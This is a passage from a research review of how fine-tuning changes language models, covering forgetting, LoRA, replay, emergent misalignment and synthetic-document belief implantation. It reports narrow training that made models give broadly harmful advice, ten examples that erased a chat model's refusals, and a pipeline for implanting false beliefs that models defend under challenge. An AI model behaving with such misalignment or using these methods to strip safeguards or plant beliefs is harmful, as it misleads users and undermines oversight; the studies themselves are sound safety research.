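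However, intruder dimensions can't be the only cause of forgetting. Training all the weights on a single task creates almost none, yet it usually causes more forgetting than LoRA. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, each task added its own intruder dimensions, and the LoRA models lost earlier tasks faster than the fully trained one.

*The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts how strong an update must be before an intruder dimension appears. The prediction was right to within a factor of two in 82.2% of layers, although intruder dimensions consistently appeared at lower strengths than predicted, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. In interventions of equal size, layers past the threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. Limiting the update in each layer cut forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, without hurting performance on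 the new task.

A new direction in this sense doesn't have to hold new knowledge. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a direction that mixes all the original ones equally has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each, so it would count as an intruder dimension even though it consists entirely of old directions. *VeFA* (2025) also objects that rearranging a matrix can lower the similarity of its directions without loss of knowledge. The experiments that weakened intruder dimensions partly answer this objection, because they measured forgetting directly. But they don't show whether an intruder dimension stores a new fact separately or changes how the model uses old features.

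### One narrow lesson, many changed answers

In Park's experiment, distance training changed the model too little outside the trained task. Other fine-tuning has far too much effect elsewhere, apparently because it shifts a feature that many answers depend on. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, first reported in 2025, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

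In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards, 20% of its answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none before. For example, when a user said she was tired of her husband, it suggested she consider hiring a hitman. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. Training on secure code had no similar effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on the intent that the training answers seem to imply.

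In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the activity of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on 44 test questions. They then added each feature to the original model's representations to test whether it caused misaligned answers. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

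Two other results suggest that the structure existed beforehand. Reinforcement learning produced the same effect in a reasoning model, even though a score carries much less information than a written answer. In a model trained on insecure code, just 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment. Wang and colleagues' method is biased towards old features, because they trained the network that identifies features on pretraining text. But that bias doesn't explain why adding an old feature to the original model is enough to produce the behaviour.

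*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful acts.

### Is it the same persona?

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a persona subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were the same, the difference between the model's representations reflected the kind of speaker. Directions found this way in four unrelated subjects overlapped 657 times as much as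 random directions would.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from its representations at every step. With this intervention, 0.0% of answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7% without it. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. Removing the directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn the bad advice and remain well behaved elsewhere.

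When Nadaf removed the directions from the weight updates instead, misalignment hardly changed (26.6% compared with 26.7%). Training could evidently reach the same representation by changing the weights in other ways. As in Park's experiment, the structure a model uses to compute an answer doesn't determine how its weights change.

There are two explanations for why the effect spreads. In the inference account, bad answers are evidence about what kind of author is writing, and the model applies that evidence to every subject. In the accumulation account, the weight changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour. Nadaf found that a fixed amount of bad data drawn from four subjects caused more misalignment than adding up the subjects' separate effects would predict. This favours the inference account, because bad advice on several subjects is stronger evidence of a bad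 adviser than bad advice on one.

Other results from the same model fit the inference account less well. The first training step on ordinary chat pushed it towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did. Nadaf's models also did not reproduce the effect of intent in their written answers: the misalignment rate was 1.8% to 5.2% after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the same code presented as educational. Such low rates in a single 14-billion-parameter model are weak evidence against the GPT-4o results, but they make the inference account less certain.

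*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different personas apart. This would disrupt an existing structure, whereas in the persona-feature account the model reuses a structure that stays intact. The paper suggests that fine-tuning on harmful data while training the model to keep answering questionnaires as each persona originally did could separate the two explanations. If the model still became misaligned with its personas intact, a shift towards one harmful persona would be enough to explain the effect.

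## When old knowledge is lost in fine-tuning, is it erased?

Fine-tuning often makes a model worse at things it could do before. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot the first set of sums it had learned within a few trials of training on a second set. But a lower score doesn't show whether training erased the old knowledge or, like many direct edits, only stopped the model from expressing it. A little training can often restore suppressed knowledge, but a developer has to teach erased knowledge again.

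### Lost abilities that return quickly

Kotha and colleagues found in 2024 that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities, according to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026). Brief training on a few old examples can also reverse some forgetting. In a test described in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Llama-2-7B-Chat at first refused every harmful request in a standard set. After ten passes through ten examples that gave the model a new identity, it refused none of them. The researchers thought it implausible that so little training could erase what a model had learned from as many as 100,000 safety examples. To restore the refusals, they collected ten harmful requests and had the original model write a refusal to each.

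*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* argues that a model can seem to lose knowledge in fine-tuning when it has only lost task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. The paper calls this spurious forgetting. In experiments with artificial data, it traces the damage to the first steps of training on a new task. It proposes keeping the bottom layers fixed as a remedy.

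However, refusing is a simple behaviour, and ten examples might be enough to teach it from scratch. A stronger test compares the recovering model with one that never had the ability, as Jain and colleagues did with plot twists. An even better test examines the model's representations while the behaviour disappears.

### A grammar with half its rules deleted

Luo and colleagues could do this because they built the artificial grammar and knew its whole structure. Every sequence starts from one symbol. Rules replace that symbol with a pair of symbols, then replace each of those with another pair, and so on for four levels, which produces 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each level has 24 possible symbols, and each symbol can expand into any of six pairs, which act as synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so each valid sequence has only one derivation.

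The researchers pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar. They then deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. The new data contained nothing new to learn, and training didn't explicitly penalise the deleted rules. Throughout, the researchers measured three things:

1. For generation, the model wrote sequences, and they counted how many symbols it had expanded with a deleted rule.
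2. For representation, they took a sequence made with kept rules, swapped one expansion for a deleted synonym, and compared the model's internal states for the two versions.
3. For comprehension, they wrote the context with deleted rules and measured how well the model predicted a last token that followed the kept rules.

The second measure is

q = (1/d) · average of h(x) · h(x′)

where x and x′ are the two versions, h is the standardised representation just before the model predicts the last token, and d is the number of entries in it. If q is close to 1, the model still treats the deleted expansion as a synonym of the kept one. As a baseline, they also calculated q for sequences in which a different symbol had replaced the original.

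Before fine-tuning, half the expansions in the model's output used rules the researchers were about to delete. This share soon fell to nearly zero at every level, while q stayed close to 1 and comprehension close to the best possible. It took orders of magnitude more training for q to fall towards the baseline, and comprehension got worse at about the same time.

Suppression began with the rules closest to the tokens and reached the top level last. The time to suppress a level was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of expansions kept and ℓ is the level. With three expansions kept, the top level took about 3^(3/2), or 5.2, times as long as the lowest. A high-level rule has a weaker effect on the next token, so deleting it produces a smaller error for training to correct. Luo and colleagues could justify this calculation only for the lowest level, and they don't know why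 the formula also works at higher levels.

The surviving knowledge was hard to bring out with a prompt. When the researchers gave the model the first half of a sequence that partly used deleted rules, the model usually continued it correctly but still used almost only kept rules. A failed prompt therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge.

### Why one loss is fast and the other slow

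The two timescales follow from the way training moves the weights. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a common optimiser, which rescales each update so that a weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, however small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in one direction, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the direction varies at random from batch to batch, many of the moves cancel and the distance grows only as η√t. To travel a distance D therefore takes

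t ≈ D/η with a steady push, and t ≈ (D/η)² with random pushes.

Training on the new data steadily makes the model less likely to use deleted rules, so the first formula applies to suppression. Luo and colleagues proposed that the average gradient neither protects nor damages the representations of those rules, so random variation in the gradient would cause the representations to drift. Halving the learning rate would then double the time it takes to suppress the rules and quadruple the time it takes to lose their representations.

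They tested this at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The generation curves coincided after rescaling time by η, and the representation curves after rescaling it by η². They also changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. Suppression then levelled off, but the representations deteriorated on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression wasn't the cause.

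Pulling the weights towards their original values delayed or prevented the loss of representations without slowing suppression. Weight decay, a common training technique that pulls weights towards zero, hastened this loss if it was strong enough. The researchers tested the two scaling laws only with Adam and in this grammar, so other models may not follow the exact powers.

### When a model stops writing French

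To see whether natural language behaves similarly, Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on passages whose sentences switched at random between English and French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. It had almost stopped writing French long before step 100.

To test whether the model could still process French, they compared its representations of normal French sentences with those of the same sentences in scrambled word order. If a model can no longer process the language, the two should be similar. The representations became more similar only after about 100 steps. Training on French alone had the same effect on English, and replacing French with Turkish, whose syntax differs more from that of English, gave similar results. The researchers found the two timescales only in some cases when they fine-tuned larger models on particular styles of computer code.

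The researchers also resumed bilingual training after different amounts of English-only training. After 100 steps of English, the model recovered its French almost at once. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed nearly as much training as a model that had never seen French. At this model's batch size, 100 steps is only about 3.3 million tokens, so a long fine-tuning run could do much more than suppress old knowledge. A larger model might keep its representations for longer. Each fine-tuning result also comes from a single random seed.

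In the grammar, relearning speed was a less reliable sign of whether knowledge had survived. Before the representations deteriorated, the model relearned rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new model learned them. But it always relearned the lowest-level rules more slowly than a new model learned them, even when their representations were intact. The new model learned these rules almost immediately, while the fine-tuned one first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning is therefore only weak evidence that knowledge was erased, although quick relearning is good evidence that it survived.

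Leaving French out of the training data is also different from correcting a fact, which replaces one answer with another. In an experiment closer to a correction, Luo and colleagues replaced the rules at one level of the grammar with newly drawn ones. At first the model could use only the levels below the change, and then it relearned the changed level and those above it. This took longer when the change was lower down, because more of the structure depended on it. But they measured only how well the model knew the new grammar, so the result doesn't show whether it retained the old rules.

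### The tokens that new data leaves out

The grammar experiments show when knowledge disappears, but not which weights are responsible. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) looked for those weights by holding parts of a model fixed during training and measuring how much forgetting this prevented. They trained models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured forgetting as the rise in prediction error on English and code.

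Much of the forgetting came from the output embeddings, the rows of the last matrix that give each token its score. The researchers froze the entries of this matrix that received the smallest gradients, mainly those for tokens that are rare in the new text. This prevented 31.3% to 51.0% of the forgetting in five models with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network prevented only 0.4% to 12.3%. But the frozen output entries made up 74% to 86% of the matrix, so the result doesn't locate the forgetting very precisely.

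The cause lies in the way the model learns from each token. If *h* is the representation from which the model predicts the next token and p is the probability it gives to some token, the gradient for that token's output row is

(p − 1)h if the token comes next, and ph if it doesn't.

An English word that never appears in the Korean text gets only gradients that lower its score. These gradients are tiny but consistent, so Adam turns them into steps of nearly full size. Each step is about g/(g + ε) of the learning rate, where g is the size of a steady gradient and ε is a small constant. With g = 10⁻⁷ and the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the step is 91% of full size. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ reduces this to 0.1%.

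Han and colleagues raised ε for the output matrix alone. This reduced forgetting by 39.4% to 67.9% in seven settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, and they found no loss of new learning. In an eighth setting, training was unstable and the smallest model collapsed.

Editing the affected rows after training recovered less than 5% of the loss, even though lowering the scores of unused words looks like suppression at the last step. Forgetting therefore can't necessarily be repaired where it starts. The rest of the network may have adapted to the altered rows by the time they were edited.

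A developer can estimate the risk of forgetting before fine-tuning by measuring what share of the tokens in the old text are rare in the new text. In Pythia-410M, the share was 33.9% for mathematics, and training on it raised error by 0.043; for code, the figures were 55.9% and 0.080; for Korean, 63.2% and 0.657. The share ranked the three subjects correctly but did not show how much more the model would forget with one than another. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, mathematics and code had similar shares, 50.6% and 52.5%, but code caused seven times as much forgetting.

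Where forgetting originates also depends on the training data. When Han and colleagues trained models to follow instructions in English, the output rows mattered much less and the feed-forward blocks mattered more. Fixing those blocks prevented 27.9% to 44.8% of the forgetting but also 3.7% to 15.4% of the new learning. With Korean instructions, the share of new learning lost rose to 16.3%–26.3%. Fixing attention blocks also prevented some forgetting with little loss of new learning, and Han and colleagues leave open how much of the forgetting originates in those blocks.

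### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers, while in reinforcement learning it receives scores for answers it writes itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods at similar performance on the new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better.

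They attribute this to how far training moves the model's answers from those of the original model. They measure the distance on the new task with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. One form of it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models give to answer *y*. Suppose the original model gives a correct answer in one wording with probability 30% and in an unusual wording with probability 0.1%. Always giving the familiar answer puts the new model at a distance of log(1/0.3), or 1.2. Always giving the unusual one puts it at log(1/0.001), or 6.9. Reinforcement learning tends to strengthen the familiar wording because the model writes it more often. A supervised data set may contain either.

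*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book that reviews this work, reports that the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). If this holds generally, a developer can estimate forgetting using only data from the new task.

The rule may not hold everywhere. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. The reinforcement-learning model kept its old abilities better than the supervised one, although its outputs had moved further from the original model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured this divergence on old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one, so the results don't directly contradict each other. A model can also change how it words its answers to old questions without getting them wrong.

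They suggest that the important factor is how much of the model's internal circuitry survives. To find the circuit for chemistry questions, they identified attention heads whose states could be swapped for those from another question to change the answer accordingly. They found 297 such heads in the original model. About 68% of these were also in the reinforcement-learning model's circuit, compared with 52% in the supervised model's.

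These percentages are less informative than they seem, because the original circuit includes over half of all the heads. The supervised model's circuit has about 265 heads, and a random selection of that size would include 46% of the original ones. Either training reorganised nearly the whole circuit in the supervised model, or the method picks many heads more or less arbitrarily. Searching the original model twice would help to distinguish the two. Also, this circuit handles the subject of the new task, so its survival doesn't directly explain why the model kept other abilities.

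The comparison has another problem. The researchers say they started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so it was not a separate alternative. They also found that reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task more slowly and sometimes left the model short of what it could have learned.

### Learning rate and the length of pretraining

A lower learning rate reduces forgetting even when the model fits the new data equally well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each on conversations with an assistant. At the same training loss, models trained with a higher learning rate did worse on six tests of general ability.

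They also measured how far the main directions of the models' representations had turned. For *k* directions, the average angle is

(1/k) Σ arccos(σᵢ)

where the σᵢ are the singular values that compare the original directions with the new ones, and equal 1 for directions that haven't moved. At any given training loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles.

This is partly because doubling the size of a training step roughly doubles the rotation of the representations but less than doubles the drop in loss. For example, suppose a small step lowers the loss by 2 units and rotates the representations by 1 degree, while a step twice as large lowers the loss by 3 units and rotates them by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 6 units then takes either three small steps, for a total rotation of 3 degrees, or two large steps, for a total of 4 degrees.

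Random drift in the grammar experiments is another reason to expect this. Suppression takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. Over that many steps, random pushes move the weights by an amount proportional to η × √(1/η), or √η, so halving the learning rate should reduce the drift by about 29% by the end of suppression. But in Rofin and colleagues' models most of the difference appeared early in training, so slow drift is unlikely to be the main cause there. Even the lowest rates caused some forgetting, and a low rate takes more computation because the model needs more steps to learn the same amount.

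Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that longer pretraining can improve a model and yet leave it worse after fine-tuning, an effect called catastrophic overtraining. Rofin and colleagues trace the problem to sharpness, a measure of how quickly the loss rises as the model's weights move away from their current values. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle where sharpness is higher, so a fine-tuning step of a given size does more damage. If this explanation is right, the damage depends on the learning rate schedule as well as the amount of pretraining text.

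### How LoRA rank changes the trade-off

LoRA limits each weight update to a few directions, so many developers expect it to protect old knowledge. Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*. QLoRA is LoRA applied to a model whose fixed weights are stored at lower precision. They trained Qwen3-4B on 1,938 questions and answers about places in 14 small cities, replacing the real names with codes so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. They then tested the same facts with 900 reworded questions.

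For each method, the table shows the checkpoint that came closest to answering 95% of the reworded questions. The last column gives the model's average score on five general benchmarks as a share of the original model's score.

| Training | Reworded questions answered | General performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 76.1% | 96.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 8 | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 93.3% | 89.9% |
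| QLoRA, rank 32 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| QLoRA, rank 64 | 90.4% | 38.8% |

Low ranks are safer partly because the model learns less. But higher ranks also did more damage for the same amount of learning. At checkpoints where the model answered about 85% of the questions correctly, rank 16 kept 91.1% of general performance and rank 32 kept 83.0%. Rank 64 kept only 34.3% at 83.1% accuracy. Rank 16 was therefore the best compromise here.

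A smaller model trained with ordinary LoRA showed the same pattern, so lower precision isn't the cause. Zheng and colleagues also found that the high-rank models differed more from the original in both outputs and weights, which fits the account of Shenfeld and colleagues. When they trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, however, scores on the general benchmarks fell by only about two percentage points with every method. They suggest that mathematics mostly strengthened skills the model already had, while the anonymous places required new associations.

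Training all the weights caused little forgetting in this experiment, but in the comparisons by Shuttleworth and colleagues it usually caused more than LoRA. The methods in this experiment also differed in precision and training settings, so it doesn't show that full training is safer in general. How well LoRA limits forgetting depends on which weights it leaves fixed. Han and colleagues found that letting the output matrix change during LoRA training multiplied forgetting by 23 in one model and by 16 in another. Raising ε for that matrix prevented the increase.

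### The number of new facts, and replay

Even LoRA of rank 1, the lowest possible, doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its old knowledge. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used it to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 new facts. Beforehand, they identified 2,732 facts that the model gave correctly with every prompt they tried.

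After learning one new fact, the model never gave the right answer for 5 of these. After learning ten, the number was 409, or 15%. It was 392 after 50 facts and 314 after 100, so the loss didn't grow steadily with the number of facts.

After training on ten facts, the model repeated a few answers across unrelated questions, giving the name of the French town Alençon 9,393 times. Such overused answers accounted for 29% of the 409 losses. This looks more like suppression than erasure, since one answer had displaced many others, but Pletenev and colleagues didn't test whether the old answers could return. The original model declined to answer about 15% of the questions, but after this training it answered all of them.

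The classic remedy is replay, which mixes old material into the new training data. Pletenev and colleagues tried a version of this with facts the model already knew. The table shows the results of teaching it 3,000 new facts in ten passes through the data. They counted a fact as lost if the model answered questions about it less reliably afterwards.

| Known facts added for each new one | New facts learned | Measure of lost knowledge |
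|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.235 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.202 |
| 10 | 48% | 0.149 |

Adding ten known facts per new one reduced the loss of old knowledge by over a third, but the model learned only half as many new facts. More training passes might have closed that gap, since the known facts seemed mainly to slow learning. Training at this ratio also lowered accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, more than training without known facts did.

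Another limit of replaying real pretraining text is that most developers who fine-tune a model don't have that text. Those who do can combine replay with other remedies. In Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on Korean, replay and a higher ε together removed 79.8% of the forgetting.

### Repairing a model after training

Some remedies work on a model that has already forgotten. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, take the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights and split it by singular value decomposition:

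W_ft − W_base = Σ sᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The method is based on the assumption that a few strong terms carry the new task, while the many weak ones are random noise left by training. It keeps only terms whose strength sᵢ is above a threshold, about 2.86 times the median strength for a square matrix, and adds them back to the original weights. It needs no data or further training.

They fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three percentage points and 55 rose by at least that much. The table compares ways to undo the losses without giving up the gains. "Accuracy on the new task" is relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

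| Method | Lost performance recovered | Other gains kept | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the strong terms | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Average the old and new weights | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| Penalise weight changes during training | 79.3% | 38.7% | 98.6% |
| Use LoRA of rank 16 | 85.8% | 4.7% | 94.9% |
| Remove changes likely to cause forgetting | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% |

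The last column understates how much new learning is lost. If fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, a model that lost the whole gain would still score 87.5% on this measure. A model that scores 97.3% could therefore have lost a good part of what it learned in fine-tuning.

The success of this repair fits the idea that noise in the updates damages old abilities. It seems to conflict with the finding by Shuttleworth and colleagues that strong new directions cause forgetting, but those directions were typical of LoRA, and Abro and Tahir repaired models in which all the weights had changed. The repair also doesn't show that the old knowledge survived in the fine-tuned model, because the method starts from a copy of the original weights, which still contain that knowledge.

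## Can training make a model believe a correction?

A developer who corrects a model usually wants it to use the new fact wherever it is relevant and to keep it when a user objects. Direct edits rarely achieve this, and ordinary fine-tuning often leaves models unable to reason with what they have learned. Researchers have therefore tried training models on thousands of documents about a single claim, with the stated aim of making the model believe it.

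Most of these experiments implant false claims, so they test corrections only indirectly. Real corrections may be easier to implant than the results suggest because, unlike false claims, they usually agree with other things the model has learned.

### What counts as belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured "belief depth", or how closely an implanted claim behaves like a fact from pretraining. They tested whether the model uses the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it, keeps it under challenge and after further reasoning, and represents it internally much as it represents statements it treats as true.

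A model might pass all these tests without believing the claim, for example by playing a character who accepts it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises this concern and notes that a model might believe a claim in one context but not in another. It adds that implanting a belief doesn't make it easier to detect, because researchers must check for it with the same methods they use for any other belief. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) avoid the problem by saying that a model believes a fact if it behaves as though it does. The experiments can establish belief only in that sense.

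### From an invented world to thousands of documents

The main training method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which uses many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues adapted it from a pipeline that Rowan Wang and colleagues had published in April 2025. It has five steps:

1. The researchers write a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
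2. A language model lists kinds of document that such a world would contain, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and proposes specific ideas for each kind.
3. The language model writes the documents, then criticises and revises each one.
4. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They fine-tune the target model to predict all this text except the tag.

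The universe context lets the researchers specify some details that a bare edit leaves open, such as whether the year keeps its length if gravity follows a different law. In the main experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B with LoRA on 40,000 documents per claim. At about 500 tokens each, the documents for each claim total about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate.

Slocum and colleagues found that generating the same number of documents from more kinds of prompt greatly improved the model's use of a claim in related tasks but hardly changed its answers to direct questions. Documents that only paraphrased the universe context helped least with the related tasks. Belief usually emerged after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and it was stronger when the documents agreed with one another and supported the claim directly. It made little difference whether the documents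 attributed the claim to real institutions, invented ones or no institution.

The tag and the web pages are meant to reduce a side effect that resembles priming, in which the model brings up the implanted subject too often. For example, a model trained to believe that an ALS drug had done very well in clinical trials might mention the drug even when giving advice on careers in healthcare policy. With the tag, the model can learn to raise the subject when the tag is present and less often when it isn't. This reduced the unwanted mentions but did not eliminate them, and it did not weaken the belief much.

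### Which claims survived scrutiny

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, from four plausibility categories. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment that used a smaller model and tested whether a probe could distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements.

| Category | Example | Belief under challenge | Could the probe detect the falsehoods? |
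|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | No |
| Events before that date | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Two of five |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Yes |

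The researchers compared training on synthetic documents with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation) and kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they split the universe context into single-sentence facts and inserted them into the model with AlphaEdit. A second model then judged whether each answer agreed more with the false claim or the true one, and they excluded ambiguous answers.

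The tests of generality measured whether models used each claim in indirectly related tasks. For the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tasks were to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and models trained on documents both used the claims in these tasks, except for some egregious claims. AlphaEdit did badly throughout. It was at a disadvantage because the universe contexts contain longer stories that don't divide neatly into subject-object pairs, but giving it more versions of each fact didn't consistently help.

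The other two methods, prompting and training on documents, gave different results when the researchers challenged the model about the false claim. They told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. One model trained on documents that falsely said Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 defended the claim by citing rural turnout, a detail from the universe context.

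Training had less stable effects when the claims were egregiously false. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. This dependence on context makes it hard to attribute belief to the model.

Slocum and colleagues compared short and long reasoning in Qwen3-32B on six implanted claims and found that the extra reasoning did almost nothing to weaken them. The model switched sides in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. They stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that, so the result may not hold for models that can reason productively for longer. They also note that developers may not have trained current models to question their own beliefs. Across several model families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models accepted the claims at least as readily as smaller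 ones.

Two comparisons make it unlikely that the trained model is simply role-playing. An untrained model instructed to pretend that a claim was true answered direct questions accordingly, but often dropped the claim when told to scrutinise its reasoning. When a false answer would have caused harm, it also dropped subtle claims and claims about past events much more often than the trained model did. However, these comparisons count only against the kind of pretence that an instruction produces, and training might produce a more persistent kind.

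When a search seemed to return a web page describing the true version, the model's belief in the false claim fell sharply, much more than it did in response to argument. But for most kinds of claim, a page supporting the false version swayed the original model about as much. The drop therefore mainly reflects the model's trust in what it has just read, and doesn't show that training had merely suppressed the old belief.

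### What the model represents as true

The first internal test used a probe trained to separate true from false statements of general knowledge. An implanted claim passed only if the probe classified it as true and the original fact as false. Claims implanted through documents passed at high rates unless they were egregiously false, which is evidence that training changed the representation of the old fact as well as adding a new one. But claims given in a prompt also passed, even though models often abandoned them under pressure, so passing this test is not a sign of lasting belief.

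In the stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction in the representations of Llama 3.1 8B that could expose implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the model and included 20 subjects on which they hadn't trained it. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The true implanted claims were a control, because a probe that detected only recent fine-tuning would misclassify them.

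The model may not disbelieve a claim even when this probe classifies it as false. The researchers found that one of the probes relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for ordinary, unremarkable text. The generated documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web pages do, so the probe may have detected their style. If so, these claims would still be distinguishable from ordinary knowledge.

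Training worked better on claims that the original model found more plausible. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility before training by giving the model multiple-choice questions and averaging the log probabilities it assigned to the false answers. This average explained about 60% of the variation among the 24 claims on most measures (r² near 0.6). The model's plausibility ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 predicted success less well. In the Outlandish experiments, by contrast, improbable keywords carried over more to unrelated prompts. Training on an improbable claim can apparently change a model's word choices a great deal without producing a stable belief.

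### A retest, and a wider cost

Sutradhar and Roger retested the method in 2026 as a baseline for their work on facts in the prompt. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. These models also used their facts in related reasoning and largely kept asserting them when challenged, though the methods compared in the study again did worse on egregious facts. The retest isn't fully independent, because it follows the earlier pipeline and both studies came partly from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

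Sutradhar and Roger add a different internal test, the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle layers into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" in the lens's output while the model answered. Models trained on one false fact still registered other false facts as false, but not the one they were trained on. This is evidence against the model internally marking the claim as an error while stating it, although disbelief could take a form that doesn't produce those words.

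The training also affected knowledge beyond the claim. Sutradhar and Roger asked the models whether various things were real or fictional and calculated

separation = average of p(e) over 24 real things − average of p(e) over 24 fictional things

where p(e) is the probability the model gives to "real" for the thing *e*. A score of 1 means perfect discrimination and 0 means none. Training on a single false fact made the models worse at this, although scores on three general benchmarks stayed about the same. One possible reason is that the documents treat invented people and institutes as real, so the model learns to accept invented names more generally.

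*What happens when you train models on false facts*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar effect inside the model. A linear probe was worse at separating true statements from false ones after the model was trained on false facts than after it was trained on neutral information. Training can therefore teach a model one claim well and still interfere with how it represents truth.

### Warnings, denials and pretence

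A model can come to believe false claims in its training text despite a clear warning that should stop a careful reader from believing them. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every document saying that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also summarised the false claims and identified what was wrong with them. Both warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones.

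The model could understand the warnings, and it recognised the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy. The original Llama model rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written even without a warning. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document fine-tuning didn't stop it from believing the false claims either.

The training objective helps explain this, because the model has to predict the document's text whether or not a warning comes first. The model could learn to predict the document's claims only after a warning, but the objective doesn't require it to limit them to that context.

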